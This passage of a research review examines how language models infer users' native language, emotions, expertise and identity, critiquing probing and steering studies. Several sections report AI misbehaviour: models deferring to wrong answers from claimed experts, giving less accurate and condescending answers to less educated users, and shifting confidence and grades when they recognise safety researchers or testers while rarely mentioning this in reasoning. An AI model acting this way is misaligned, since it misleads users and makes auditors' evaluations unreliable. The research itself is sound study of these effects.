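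These rates probably understate how much the models infer about users. Someone who has just received the right answer to a mathematics problem has little reason to react to it and may well ask about something else, but the judge counted a new question as a failure. A model can also adapt its answer to a beginner even if it can't imitate how a beginner writes.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that more post-training can raise the rate of genuine follow-ups. After they trained the smaller Qwen3.5-2B to work well with a user over several messages, it produced more of them, even though it was never trained to write the user's part. Training that depends on how the user will react may therefore improve a model's predictions of the user, even if it only adjusts the assistant's answers. The researchers tested no base models, so their results don't show that the models' original post-training lowered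 the rate.

A fairer comparison would use real conversations and measure how much probability a base model and its chat version assign to what the user wrote next. The base model would have an advantage, because predicting text is all it was trained to do. Researchers could adjust for this by measuring how much each version's prediction improves when it is given the earlier conversation rather than someone else's.

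### How faulty training data changed what Claude inferred

Post-training can improve a model's guesses about users when developers train for it. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to assign descriptive tags to users. Adding reinforcement learning after instruction tuning made its tags more accurate, complete and consistent. The report measures only the model's answers, and its internal activations may have changed less than those answers did.

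Post-training seems to have accidentally taught Claude Opus 4.6 to guess a user trait. Early training versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Before the model's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this using their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

In one conversation, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch. The descriptions already referred to Russian at earlier words, and they repeatedly included the idea that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

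The autoencoders' descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers checked whether foreign languages would have appeared in them anyway. They counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual answer appeared often, and well before the answer began, while other foreign languages almost never appeared.

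The language often showed up before the message contained any plausible clue to it, so the researchers suspected the training data. They guessed that some instruction-tuning examples were originally in another language, and that someone had translated the user's message into English but not the answer. They later found such examples.

Such examples could produce the behavior because each one rewards the model for predicting, say, a Russian answer to an English message. A model can only do this well if it can tell which English messages were translated from Russian, and translations often keep traces of the original, such as unusual word order. The faulty examples therefore encouraged the model to guess the user's native language and answer in it. When it did the same with ordinary English messages, its guesses were often wrong.

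The case is good evidence that the model represented the language of its answer in advance, and the matching examples make the suspected cause likely. To confirm that cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops. Whether the model had a belief about the user is less certain. The same activations could represent a plan to answer in Russian, which the autoencoder misdescribed as a fact about the user. Researchers could test this by asking the model, in English, for something that depends on the user's background but not on the language of the answer, such as which holidays to plan around.

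The case also doesn't show what the base model had inferred. Qwen3-8B's activations contain information about the native language of people who write English essays, so a base model might well pick up this information too. Instruction tuning may then have taught Claude to act on a guess it already made, or to make that guess far too readily. Running the autoencoder on the base model with the same five conversations could help tell these possibilities apart by showing whether the descriptions mention Russian before instruction tuning.

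## Inferring how the user feels

A user's gender or education usually stays the same throughout a conversation, but their mood can change from one message to the next. Mood is also easy to confuse with the tone of the text, an emotion the text may mention, or the emotion the assistant's reply will express. The invented messages below show how these can differ.

| Message | Tone | Emotion mentioned | User's likely emotion | Likely emotion of the reply |
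|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My friend rang me in tears last night. Which helplines are open at weekends?" | Calm | Sadness | Calm, some concern | Sympathy |
| "They changed the locks while I was at work. Where can I leave a dog overnight?" | Flat | None | Distress | Sympathy |
| "NOOO that ending!!! I can't even" | Extreme | None | Enjoyment | Cheerfulness |
| "I'm furious. You deleted my file." | Curt | Anger | Anger | Calm apology |

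In most conversations the four probably match, so a probe can score well whichever one it detects. In the minimal-pair study, for instance, slang changed the mood probe's output, although slang is weak evidence of how someone feels.

### A calm user with a distressed friend

Researchers can separate the user's emotion from other emotions mentioned in the text by writing pairs of messages that swap who feels what. One message could be "I'm calm about the results, but my friend is panicking", and the other "I'm panicking about the results, but my friend is calm". Both contain the same words, so a program that counts single words cannot tell them apart. A probe that detects the user's emotion should score only the second message high for distress, while a probe that responds to the word "panicking" will score both about the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's training messages about poor users with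 rich neighbors used the same idea.

A program that counts pairs of words could still pass this test by looking for "I'm panicking". A harder version would leave out the emotion words and describe only what happened to the user or the friend.

Researchers can test for the effect of tone by adding capital letters and exclamation marks to a message without changing the situation it describes. The probe's output may reasonably change a little, since people write like this when they are upset. If it changes more than it does when the situation changes, the probe is mostly measuring tone.

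The assistant's emotion needs a different test, which keeps the user's message the same and uses the system prompt to change the style of the reply. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) showed that a one-line system prompt can do this. With no system prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B gave a sad reply to 56% of sad messages. With the prompt "You are very emotional", that share rose to 95%, but most of the model's sad replies were then to messages that weren't sad. A probe for the user's emotion should give about the same reading under both prompts.

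The same study suggests that chat models carry information about the user's emotion even when they express a different one. Qwen3-4B replied angrily to only 18% of angry messages, but a probe on its activations could identify the emotion of the user's message hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable the longest. However, the probe may be picking up clues from the reply itself, since a reply that begins by apologizing for a frustrating experience also reveals that the user was angry. To test this, researchers would need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the reply.

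### Emotion without emotion words

A probe that detects sadness in "I was devastated" may only be detecting the word "devastated". *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this with 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions through situations and behavior alone. In one grief scene, for example, a woman's table is set for two, with a photograph and a small urn opposite her seat. Each emotion appeared in three different settings so that the topic would not reveal it.

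Keeman trained probes on three base models from the Llama and Gemma families and on their instruction-tuned versions. In all six models, the probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.999). Vivid writing does not explain this result, because the probe's average probability of "emotional" was 4% on 24 neutral scenes with just as much detail, compared with 99.9% on the emotional scenes.

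Naming the emotion was slightly harder, and the base model did slightly better in each pair. The AUC was 0.954 before instruction tuning and 0.933 after for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 0.988 and 0.981 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.989 and 0.987 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is not good evidence that tuning made the models worse, but there was no sign of improvement either. The simpler test could not have shown an improvement, because the base models already had the maximum score.

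The scenes rule out emotion words as the explanation, but they don't show whose emotion the model represents. The grieving woman is a character in a text, and a user who pasted in the scene might feel nothing.

### Does post-training sharpen the inference?

The evidence that post-training helps models infer emotion is weak, and the direction of the effect depends on the model family. Zhang and Zhong claim most directly that it helps. They collected about 400,000 Reddit-style texts, some real and others rewritten or invented by a language model. They then trained probes on the final layer of seven models, before and after post-training, to sort the texts into six emotions and "neutral", a task where guessing would be right 14% of the time.

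| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.5% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5% | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

Zhang and Zhong conclude that post-training sharpens the representation of emotion. When the base and post-trained models were given the same plain text, though, accuracy after post-training rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in the Qwen models and fell by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the Llama models. The post-trained models beat their base models in every case only when their input was also in the chat format. In that format the probe reads the last marker after the text, which gives the post-trained models a few more tokens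 than the base models had to gather what they have inferred.

The labels may also favor Qwen. Qwen3-32B, a larger post-trained model from the same family, assigned the emotion labels and wrote many of the texts. A smaller post-trained Qwen model may have learned to judge emotion in a similar way, which would make its activations better at predicting those labels even if the model was no better at recognizing emotion. Some labels also look wrong. The paper's example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

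### Two studies of small models

Two studies from April 2026 compared emotion vectors in small base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Both used stories and short passages to study emotion in general, and neither isolated the user's emotion. They attribute the differences to RLHF, but any stage of post-training could be responsible because they compared only the base and final versions of each model.

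In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed a vector for each of 20 emotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral text from the average for emotional text. Some vectors came from stories the model wrote in response to a prompt, and others from passages it read. Jeong measured how much the emotions overlap by averaging the cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors, and counts a lower value as better.

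| Model | Writing, base | Writing, tuned | Reading, base | Reading, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 | 0.441 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.630 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.601 |

Post-training separated the emotions much more clearly in Llama 3.2 3B when the model was writing, but made no difference in Mistral. As the paper acknowledges, though, base models often fail to follow instructions such as "write a sad story". If a model's sad and angry stories are similar, its vectors for sadness and anger will also be similar, even if it represents the emotions well.

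Reading avoids this problem because both versions process the same passages. The change in Llama 3.2 3B during reading was only 0.07. Reading is also closer to processing a user's message, while writing is closer to expressing emotion as an assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have affected how this model expresses emotion more than how it recognizes it.

A lower score is not always an improvement, however. Random directions would score lower still, and vectors for "nervous" and "anxious" should be similar. The vectors also share whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text. Suppose each vector consists of this shared part and a part of its own, and the separate parts are at right angles to each other. Then

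average cosine = (length of shared part)² / (length of whole vector)²

In this simple account, the shared part of Llama's writing vectors fell from 63% to 44% of their squared length. The emotions could become easier to tell apart, or the model could respond less to emotional writing in general.

The follow-up study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), removed the shared part by subtracting the average over all 21 categories (the same 20 emotions plus "neutral"). It used only passages that the models read. For each model, Jeong ranked all 210 pairs of categories by similarity and compared the rankings before and after tuning. A lower rank correlation means that the ranking changed more, but doesn't show whether the change was good or bad.

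The correlation ranged from 0.918 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 0.985 (Mistral) in five model families. In the sixth, Google's Gemma-3 1B, it was only 0.190. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganizes emotion representations only if pretraining has left them poorly organized, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one model.

The Gemma result may not reflect a real change. In the base model, activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Jeong considers comparisons unreliable above 0.95, and the tuned model's average was still 0.982. The comparison also used layer 9 of the base model and layer 15 of the tuned one, because the method picks the best layer for each version separately.

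The study also measures the spread of the similarities between emotions, but it is unclear whether a larger or smaller spread is better. The paper first describes a larger spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions better, but then treats a fall from 0.333 to 0.165 in Gemma as progress.

### A larger test on Gemma 2

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the comparison on three sizes of Gemma 2 with far more data, using 205,200 stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions. Even in the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the similarities between emotions were nearly the same before and after tuning, with an average correlation above 0.99 at every depth. A small model's emotion vectors can therefore stay almost unchanged after tuning, although Gemma 2 2B is twice the size of Gemma-3 1B.

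Hollowell also compared the vectors with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Tuning brought the vectors closer to the pleasantness ratings, raising the correlation by 0.06 on average, but moved them further from the intensity ratings, lowering the correlation by 0.08. Both changes were smaller than the threshold of 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance, but they are probably real, because each went in the same direction at all three sizes.

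The method comes from Anthropic researchers, who had extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell reports that they found post-training changed Claude's emotion representations more in the middle and late layers than in the early ones. The similarities between emotions in Gemma 2 also changed more in later layers, but in the 27-billion-parameter model this pattern depended on the last two layers.

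In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether emotions fall in the same relative positions for human-written texts as for artificial sentences. According to Hollowell's summary, the positions matched more closely in tuned models than in base models, but the distances between neighboring emotions were more distorted.

### Probing a user's distress

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) probed for the user's own distress. They took 472 Reddit posts by people seeking support, split each into short messages, and sent these one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. At each turn, a probe classified the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. They trained the probe on other conversations, in which a language model had labeled the user's level of distress.

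The probe's output agreed with human ratings of the posts 57% of the time and tended to be higher than them. When people had rated a post as showing no distress, the probe agreed for only 18% of that post's messages. Star and colleagues interpret this as the model overestimating distress, since they want the probe to measure what the model believes, not how distressed the user actually is. But the bias could also come from the model that supplied the labels. The human ratings also covered whole posts, while the probe gave a new reading after each message.

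It is also unclear whose distress the probe detects. Someone asking for support is usually the distressed person in the story, so the probe could score well in training without telling the user apart from other people. Some of the Reddit posts came from forums for parents, where a calm father might describe a frightened child. Swapping who is calm and who is frightened in such messages would test whether the probe tracks the user's distress.

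The share of Llama's replies that explained facts or skills fell from 36% when the probe detected no distress to 8% at the highest level of distress, and OLMo's replies showed a similar decline. Reassurance became more common in Llama but not in OLMo. An internal estimate of distress may not cause these changes, because a message about a breakup may both sound distressed and give the model less to explain. Steering the model along the probe's direction while keeping the message the same could separate the two explanations. This matters because an assistant that can detect distress could use that ability to help vulnerable users or to exploit them.

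The user's emotion has less effect when the task has a fixed answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about the user's feelings before test questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. In most cases this barely changed the accuracy of three chat models, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, stronger wording such as "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. The models may still have encoded the fear without changing their answers, since the correct answer to a medical question doesn't depend on the user's mood.

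Star and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but researchers could repeat their test at each of OLMo 3's training stages. If the distress probes were better at later stages at distinguishing a distressed user from a calm user with a distressed friend, that would be much more direct evidence that post-training improves a model's inferences about how its users feel.

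## Inferring what the user knows, and recognizing who the user is

A hospital pharmacist who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction can reveal what she knows by mentioning her degree, saying she is a pharmacist, or naming the liver enzyme involved. Her degree is little help in guessing whether she understands tax law, and anyone can claim to be a pharmacist. If the conversation includes her email address, the model might also recognize her as the author of a textbook. Recognizing her is potentially the most informative, because the model can then use whatever it learned about her from its training text.

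*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) points out that anyone can paste in a question full of jargon, so the knowledge shown in a message may not be the user's own. It reports that models' estimates of a user's expertise on a particular question often changed between runs. A majority vote over several runs made the estimates steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. The education probes described earlier can't separate the knowledge a user shows from other clues, because GPT-3.5 could have used any of them to play an educated user.

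### When a user claims to be an expert

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a claim of expertise makes models more likely to agree with a wrong answer. They gave seven open models multiple-choice exam questions and added that the user believed one of the wrong options. When the prompt gave only this opinion, the models chose the user's option 64% of the time on average. The researchers then introduced the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. In another version, they attributed the opinion to a third person described in the same way. The table shows how often each model chose that person's wrong option.

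| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Third person is a beginner | Third person is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65% | 64% | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51% | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | 91% | 88% | 77% | 71% |

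Wang and colleagues conclude that the user's expertise hardly matters. That is fair for six of the seven models, although the seventh, Pythia, agreed with experts 7 percentage points more often than with beginners. But expertise raised agreement with a third person by 9 to 11 points in Qwen, Llama and OLMoE, so these models must distinguish beginners from experts at some point.

The paper also concludes that models don't represent the user's expertise internally. Its main evidence comes from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where it uses principal component analysis to reduce activations to the few directions in which they vary most, then compares the average for each kind of prompt. The averages for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997. The average for prompts with only an opinion pointed in nearly the opposite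 direction, with similarities of about −0.96 to −1.

This is weak evidence that expertise is missing. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the overall average, so if three of four equal-sized groups lie close together, the fourth must point the opposite way from them. The opinion-only prompts also lacked a sentence introducing the user, and that difference probably outweighed the smaller one between a beginner and an expert. A linear probe might have found the smaller difference, but the researchers didn't train one.

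In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for the user's expertise in the middle layers of three chat models, including Llama 3 8B. They computed it by averaging the activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for statements by novices. Steering toward "expert" raised the reading level of the answers, as measured by sentence length, word length and the share of unfamiliar words. Users also scored higher on this direction when they mentioned a profession relevant to their question than when they mentioned an unrelated one, so the direction doesn't just detect words such as "studied".

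Other studies have found that expertise does affect agreement. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that four models were more likely to yield to a user who disagreed with them if the user claimed to be an expert in the field. The claim made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to yield in general. In GPT-5.4, it only changed how sharply the rate of yielding rose with the model's uncertainty, and in Olmo 3.1 32B it did both.

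In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models medical exam questions with a hint that a third person favored a wrong answer. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly fell to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. The same hint had almost no effect when the person was a first-year medical student.

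Prompt order may explain part of the disagreement, because these hints came after the question, while Wang and colleagues put the opinion before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving a claim of authority from the start of the prompt to the end raised agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. It also reports that instruction tuning had a pronounced effect. But the base version of Llama 3.1 already agreed with several authorities more often than any of the five models agreed with a single authority, so some deference to authority exists before post-training.

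A model can reasonably give more weight to an expert's answer than to a beginner's. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each, and the user chooses B. If beginners choose the right option 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, a beginner's choice doubles the odds of B against A, from 1:7 to 2:7, and the model should stay with A. If experts choose the right option 91% of the time and each wrong one 3% of the time, an expert's choice raises the odds of B about thirtyfold, to roughly 4:1, and the model should switch. Researchers can't distinguish this kind of trust from flattery with an experiment in which the expert is always wrong.

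Models also seem to handle a user's claim differently from an outside source's. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a user who claimed to be a domain expert or to a "verified source". In Qwen3.5-27B, removing a direction found from the source prompts cut agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and with the user by 17. Removing a direction found from the user prompts cut agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. However, they found the user direction by comparing the user prompts with prompts that contained no opinion, so it may represent the user having an opinion rather than claiming expertise.

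### Impressions of warmth and competence

Users also give an impression of competence without claiming anything. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied impressions of a writer's warmth and competence, the two dimensions of a widely used psychological model of stereotypes. They had three chat models each write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer.

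When asked about the user, the models gave answers that matched the intended trait only 48% to 57% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Llama 3.1 8B called 96% of the users warm and 98% competent. It was more accurate when asked about the author of a quoted text, at 81% for warmth and 65% for competence.

Deas and McKeown therefore trained probes, which were about 80% to 90% accurate for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. At most layers, the probes beat a classifier that counted words. But this classifier ignored capitalization and punctuation, which can suggest that a writer is careless. The labels were also the traits the model had been told to portray, so the probes show that a model can recognize its own stereotypes, which may differ from the impressions it forms of real users.

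The researchers also applied the probes to 2,000 real messages. Users who scored higher on competence tended to get replies with fewer hedging words, but the difference was small when the researchers simply split the messages into two groups. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.72 hedging words per reply for the lower-scoring group and 0.62 for the higher-scoring group. Question difficulty might explain the pattern equally well. The probes also gave texts in African American Language lower competence scores than matching texts in White Mainstream English.

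Deas and McKeown also asked the base models the same questions, which allows a rare comparison of models' answers about a user before and after post-training. The table shows how often each version gave the positive answer.

| Model and answer | About the user, base | About the user, tuned | About a quoted author, base | About a quoted author, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, "warm" | 97% | 100% | 92% | 21% |
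| Llama 3.2 1B, "competent" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "warm" | 48% | 96% | 7% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "competent" | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B, "warm" | 100% | 99% | 99% | 68% |
| OLMo 2 7B, "competent" | 99% | 75% | 99% | 60% |

The researchers suggest that post-training may bring out the bias toward positive answers about the user. Only Llama 3.1's answers about warmth clearly fit that explanation, and OLMo 2's answers about competence changed in the opposite direction. A clearer pattern is that the tuned models gave more balanced answers about a quoted author, while their answers about the user mostly stayed positive. The base models may have preferred whichever option came first, and their prompts were worded differently from the tuned models' prompts. The probes covered only the tuned models, so they don't show whether post-training changed the impressions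 themselves.

### Worse answers for less educated users

A low estimate of a user's knowledge could also make the answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave fewer correct answers to less educated users than with no biography. On science exam questions, the drop was clear only for Claude. Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending.

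The researchers suspect that RLHF contributed. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. But the researchers tested no base models, and learning to predict text could have the same effect, since a wrong answer is more likely to follow a naive introduction than a scholarly one. They acknowledge that the biographies they used exaggerated the traits, which may have inflated the results.

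Fuentes and Mueller ran the closest newer test, though on models about as old. The reading level of the answers varied with users' stated education and income, but hardly with gender or race. A simpler answer may help a reader if it is correct, but the study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether less educated users still get worse information.

### Recognizing a particular person

Claude Fable 5.2 can often name the writer of an anonymous text, but many assistants don't need that ability because their software supplies the user's identity. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether recognizing the user changes a model's behavior on tasks where identity should be irrelevant. They identified the user through the ordinary context of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which included an email address, a folder named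 after the user, and a memory file with the user's name and job or employer.

The researchers used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities outside AI such as actors and athletes, and invented members of the general public. Comparing the well-known AI people with their invented colleagues isolates the effect of the name, and comparing those colleagues with the invented members of the public isolates the effect of the employer.

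Claude had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma and give its confidence in that prediction, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task and Sonnet 5 did the others, with 100 items per task.

The average shifts were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions about itself and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem than with the general public. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. It reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often when asked about its confidence in the dilemmas and 10 percentage points more often on borderline requests, though it refused those requests about as often. The invented colleagues had smaller effects in the same direction. Fame alone doesn't explain the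 shifts, because Claude's confidence in its predictions was almost unchanged with celebrities outside AI.

Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, this confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude reasoned 25 points more often. Zhong and colleagues describe the fall in confidence as nearly eight standard deviations, which sounds enormous because members of the general public barely differ from one another. Their averages have a standard deviation of 0.45 points from random noise and 0.44 from lasting differences between identities. Together these give

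√(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63

and 5.0 / 0.63 ≈ 7.9. The shift is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but Askell would hardly notice it in a conversation.

On borderline requests, Claude was suspicious of Askell 7.3 points less often than of the general public, and suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. Safety researchers were only 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the top 10 in a ranking of overall effects. The study found no sign that any of these people had sought different treatment.

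The researchers chose tasks and models that had already shown an effect in a smaller pilot study. Several tasks that were more objective, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model gaming its reward, had shown no effect. The results therefore show that recognition can change a model's behavior, but they probably overstate how much it does so across tasks.

### Stating a job and being recognized

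A user's stated job can also affect a model's responses when the model doesn't recognize the user. Zhong and colleagues invented 32 employees of AI companies and gave them different job descriptions. When the job was testing AI models for misaligned behavior, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 3.8 points on average, more than it did with well-known people in AI. Claude also mentioned the situation far more often in its reasoning. For some of these identities, it raised the possibility of an evaluation in 48% of responses and referred to the user's identity in 25%.

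With reasoning switched off, the effect of the stated job shrank to 1.7 points, 45% of its original size. The effect of well-known AI people kept 80% to 83% of its size, and Askell's effect hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the two effects probably don't work in entirely the same way, since the stated job depends more on explicit reasoning. But explicit reasoning accounts for only part of the stated job's effect, because even without reasoning it was larger than the average effect of a well-known person, which was 1.1 to 1.3 points.

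### The same shifts with fewer mentions

To find out whether the effect was specific to Claude Sonnet, Zhong and colleagues ran a smaller test on 24 models. These included several versions each of GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Gemini Flash, as well as Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. The researchers compared Askell with two invented people, each with an Anthropic email address in one version and a Gmail address in the other. In 22 of the models, Askell's identity lowered confidence relative to the Gmail versions, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. It also lowered grades in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and newer versions didn't consistently shift more or less than older ones.

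The person with the largest effect depends on the model. Of the 280 identities tested on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th. An invented employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ranked second. The model can't have recognized an invented person, so that effect must come from the employer, associations with the name, or chance.

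Newer models refer to the user's identity much less often in their reasoning, which makes these shifts harder for auditors to notice. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. The rate was also lower in newer GLM and DeepSeek models than in earlier ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception among recent models, at 63%.

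Part of this decline may come from how the researchers measured it. For some closed models they could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out passing remarks about the user. They also counted responses without any reasoning as not mentioning the user, so a model that reasons less often would score lower. But summaries are unlikely to explain the whole decline, because it also appears in the open models GLM and DeepSeek.

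### Where the shifts could come from

Zhong and colleagues compared released models that differ in pretraining data and size as well as post-training, so their study can't show that post-training caused the shifts or made the models mention the user less.

Pretraining alone could produce the shifts. Safety researchers often appear in texts about what AI systems get wrong, so a model trained to predict text might continue a conversation with one of them more cautiously. This would explain why models from several companies shift in the same direction, since they learn from much of the same web text. But the companies may also use similar post-training methods. For example, if training rewards modest answers in conversations about AI safety, a model might also answer modestly when talking with people whose names it associates with the subject. Testing the same identities on a base model and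 each later version could separate these explanations, provided the base model already recognizes the names.

Claude may also treat a safety researcher's question as a likely test. The effect of users saying they work in AI testing fits this explanation. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned a possible evaluation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the responses checked. But a model can represent something without mentioning it, and the researchers didn't examine activations, so they couldn't rule this explanation out.

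Some of the shifts might be appropriate. Someone who studies AI behavior may want a more careful estimate of what Claude would do, and the lower confidence might be more accurate, though the study didn't check Claude's estimates against its actual behavior. The lower grades are harder to justify, because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on who asks for the grade.

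## When an inferred trait changes the answer

In August 2026, the minimal-pair study tested whether a model's guesses about a user change its advice. In three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B), steering the activations toward a higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. The study then tested three much larger commercial models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, using only their conversations.

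One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both asked the same salary question. After the models answered, the author asked them to estimate each user's income. Gemini guessed roughly $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and $85,000 for the second, but had recommended salaries of about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT refused to estimate an income but named "Aspen" and "boarding school" as cues.

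Taking $900,000 as Gemini's first guess, the sensitivity of its advice to inferred income was

ln(147.5 / 145) / ln(900 / 85) ≈ 0.007

At that rate, doubling the inferred income would raise the recommended salary by about 0.5%, or $700.

Names had little effect on practical advice. When the models wrote stories, they gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000, but they assumed $4,000 a month for both when users with those names asked for help with a budget. When users signed questions about chest symptoms with various names, all 40 answers advised them to take the symptoms seriously.

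Users' writing style affected leisure suggestions. Book requests that included a friendly greeting and an emoji got more romance recommendations, while blunt requests got more science fiction and thrillers. Travel advice emphasized safety and wellness more for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife more for those who seemed masculine.

The author hypothesizes that post-training leaves a model's social associations in place but changes when they can influence an answer. They would have little influence on salary or medical advice, where using them looks like discrimination, and more on book and holiday recommendations, where it looks like personalization.

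The study can't establish this, because it used few prompts and no base models. The 141% and the 2% are also not comparable, since steering can push an activation much further than a conversation would. An emoji may simply indicate that the sender wants a lighter book, whoever they are. The type of question could explain the rest. A job has a market salary regardless of the applicant's childhood, but "looking for a book recommendation" has no right answer, so any clue in the message can affect the response. A base model might show the same difference between the two kinds of question.

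### Career advice and gendered sports

Career advice is on the protected side of the proposed boundary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested it with 200 pairs of jobs, one stereotypically male and the other female. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open model GPT-OSS which job suited the user, five times per pair. In one version, the user stated a gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?" In the other, the question left out gender, but the system prompt listed a sport the user did, to imitate ChatGPT's memory. They picked sports that their probes associated with men or women.

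GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the requests for a job recommendation that stated a gender, and asked for more context. When given only a sport, it recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time for a male-associated sport and 62.5% for a female-associated one, each with an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points. The paper also describes its measure as the share of stereotypical recommendations, so the 62.5% may refer to stereotypically female jobs. In that case, GPT-5 recommended the male job 37.5% of the time for a female-associated sport, and the gap is larger.

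GPT-5 therefore did let personal cues affect its career advice. It seems to have learned only to avoid linking gender and work explicitly, not to keep gender from influencing its advice. The commercial models in the August study, by contrast, tailored their advice when a user wrote "I am a woman" but not when the same request was signed with a woman's name.

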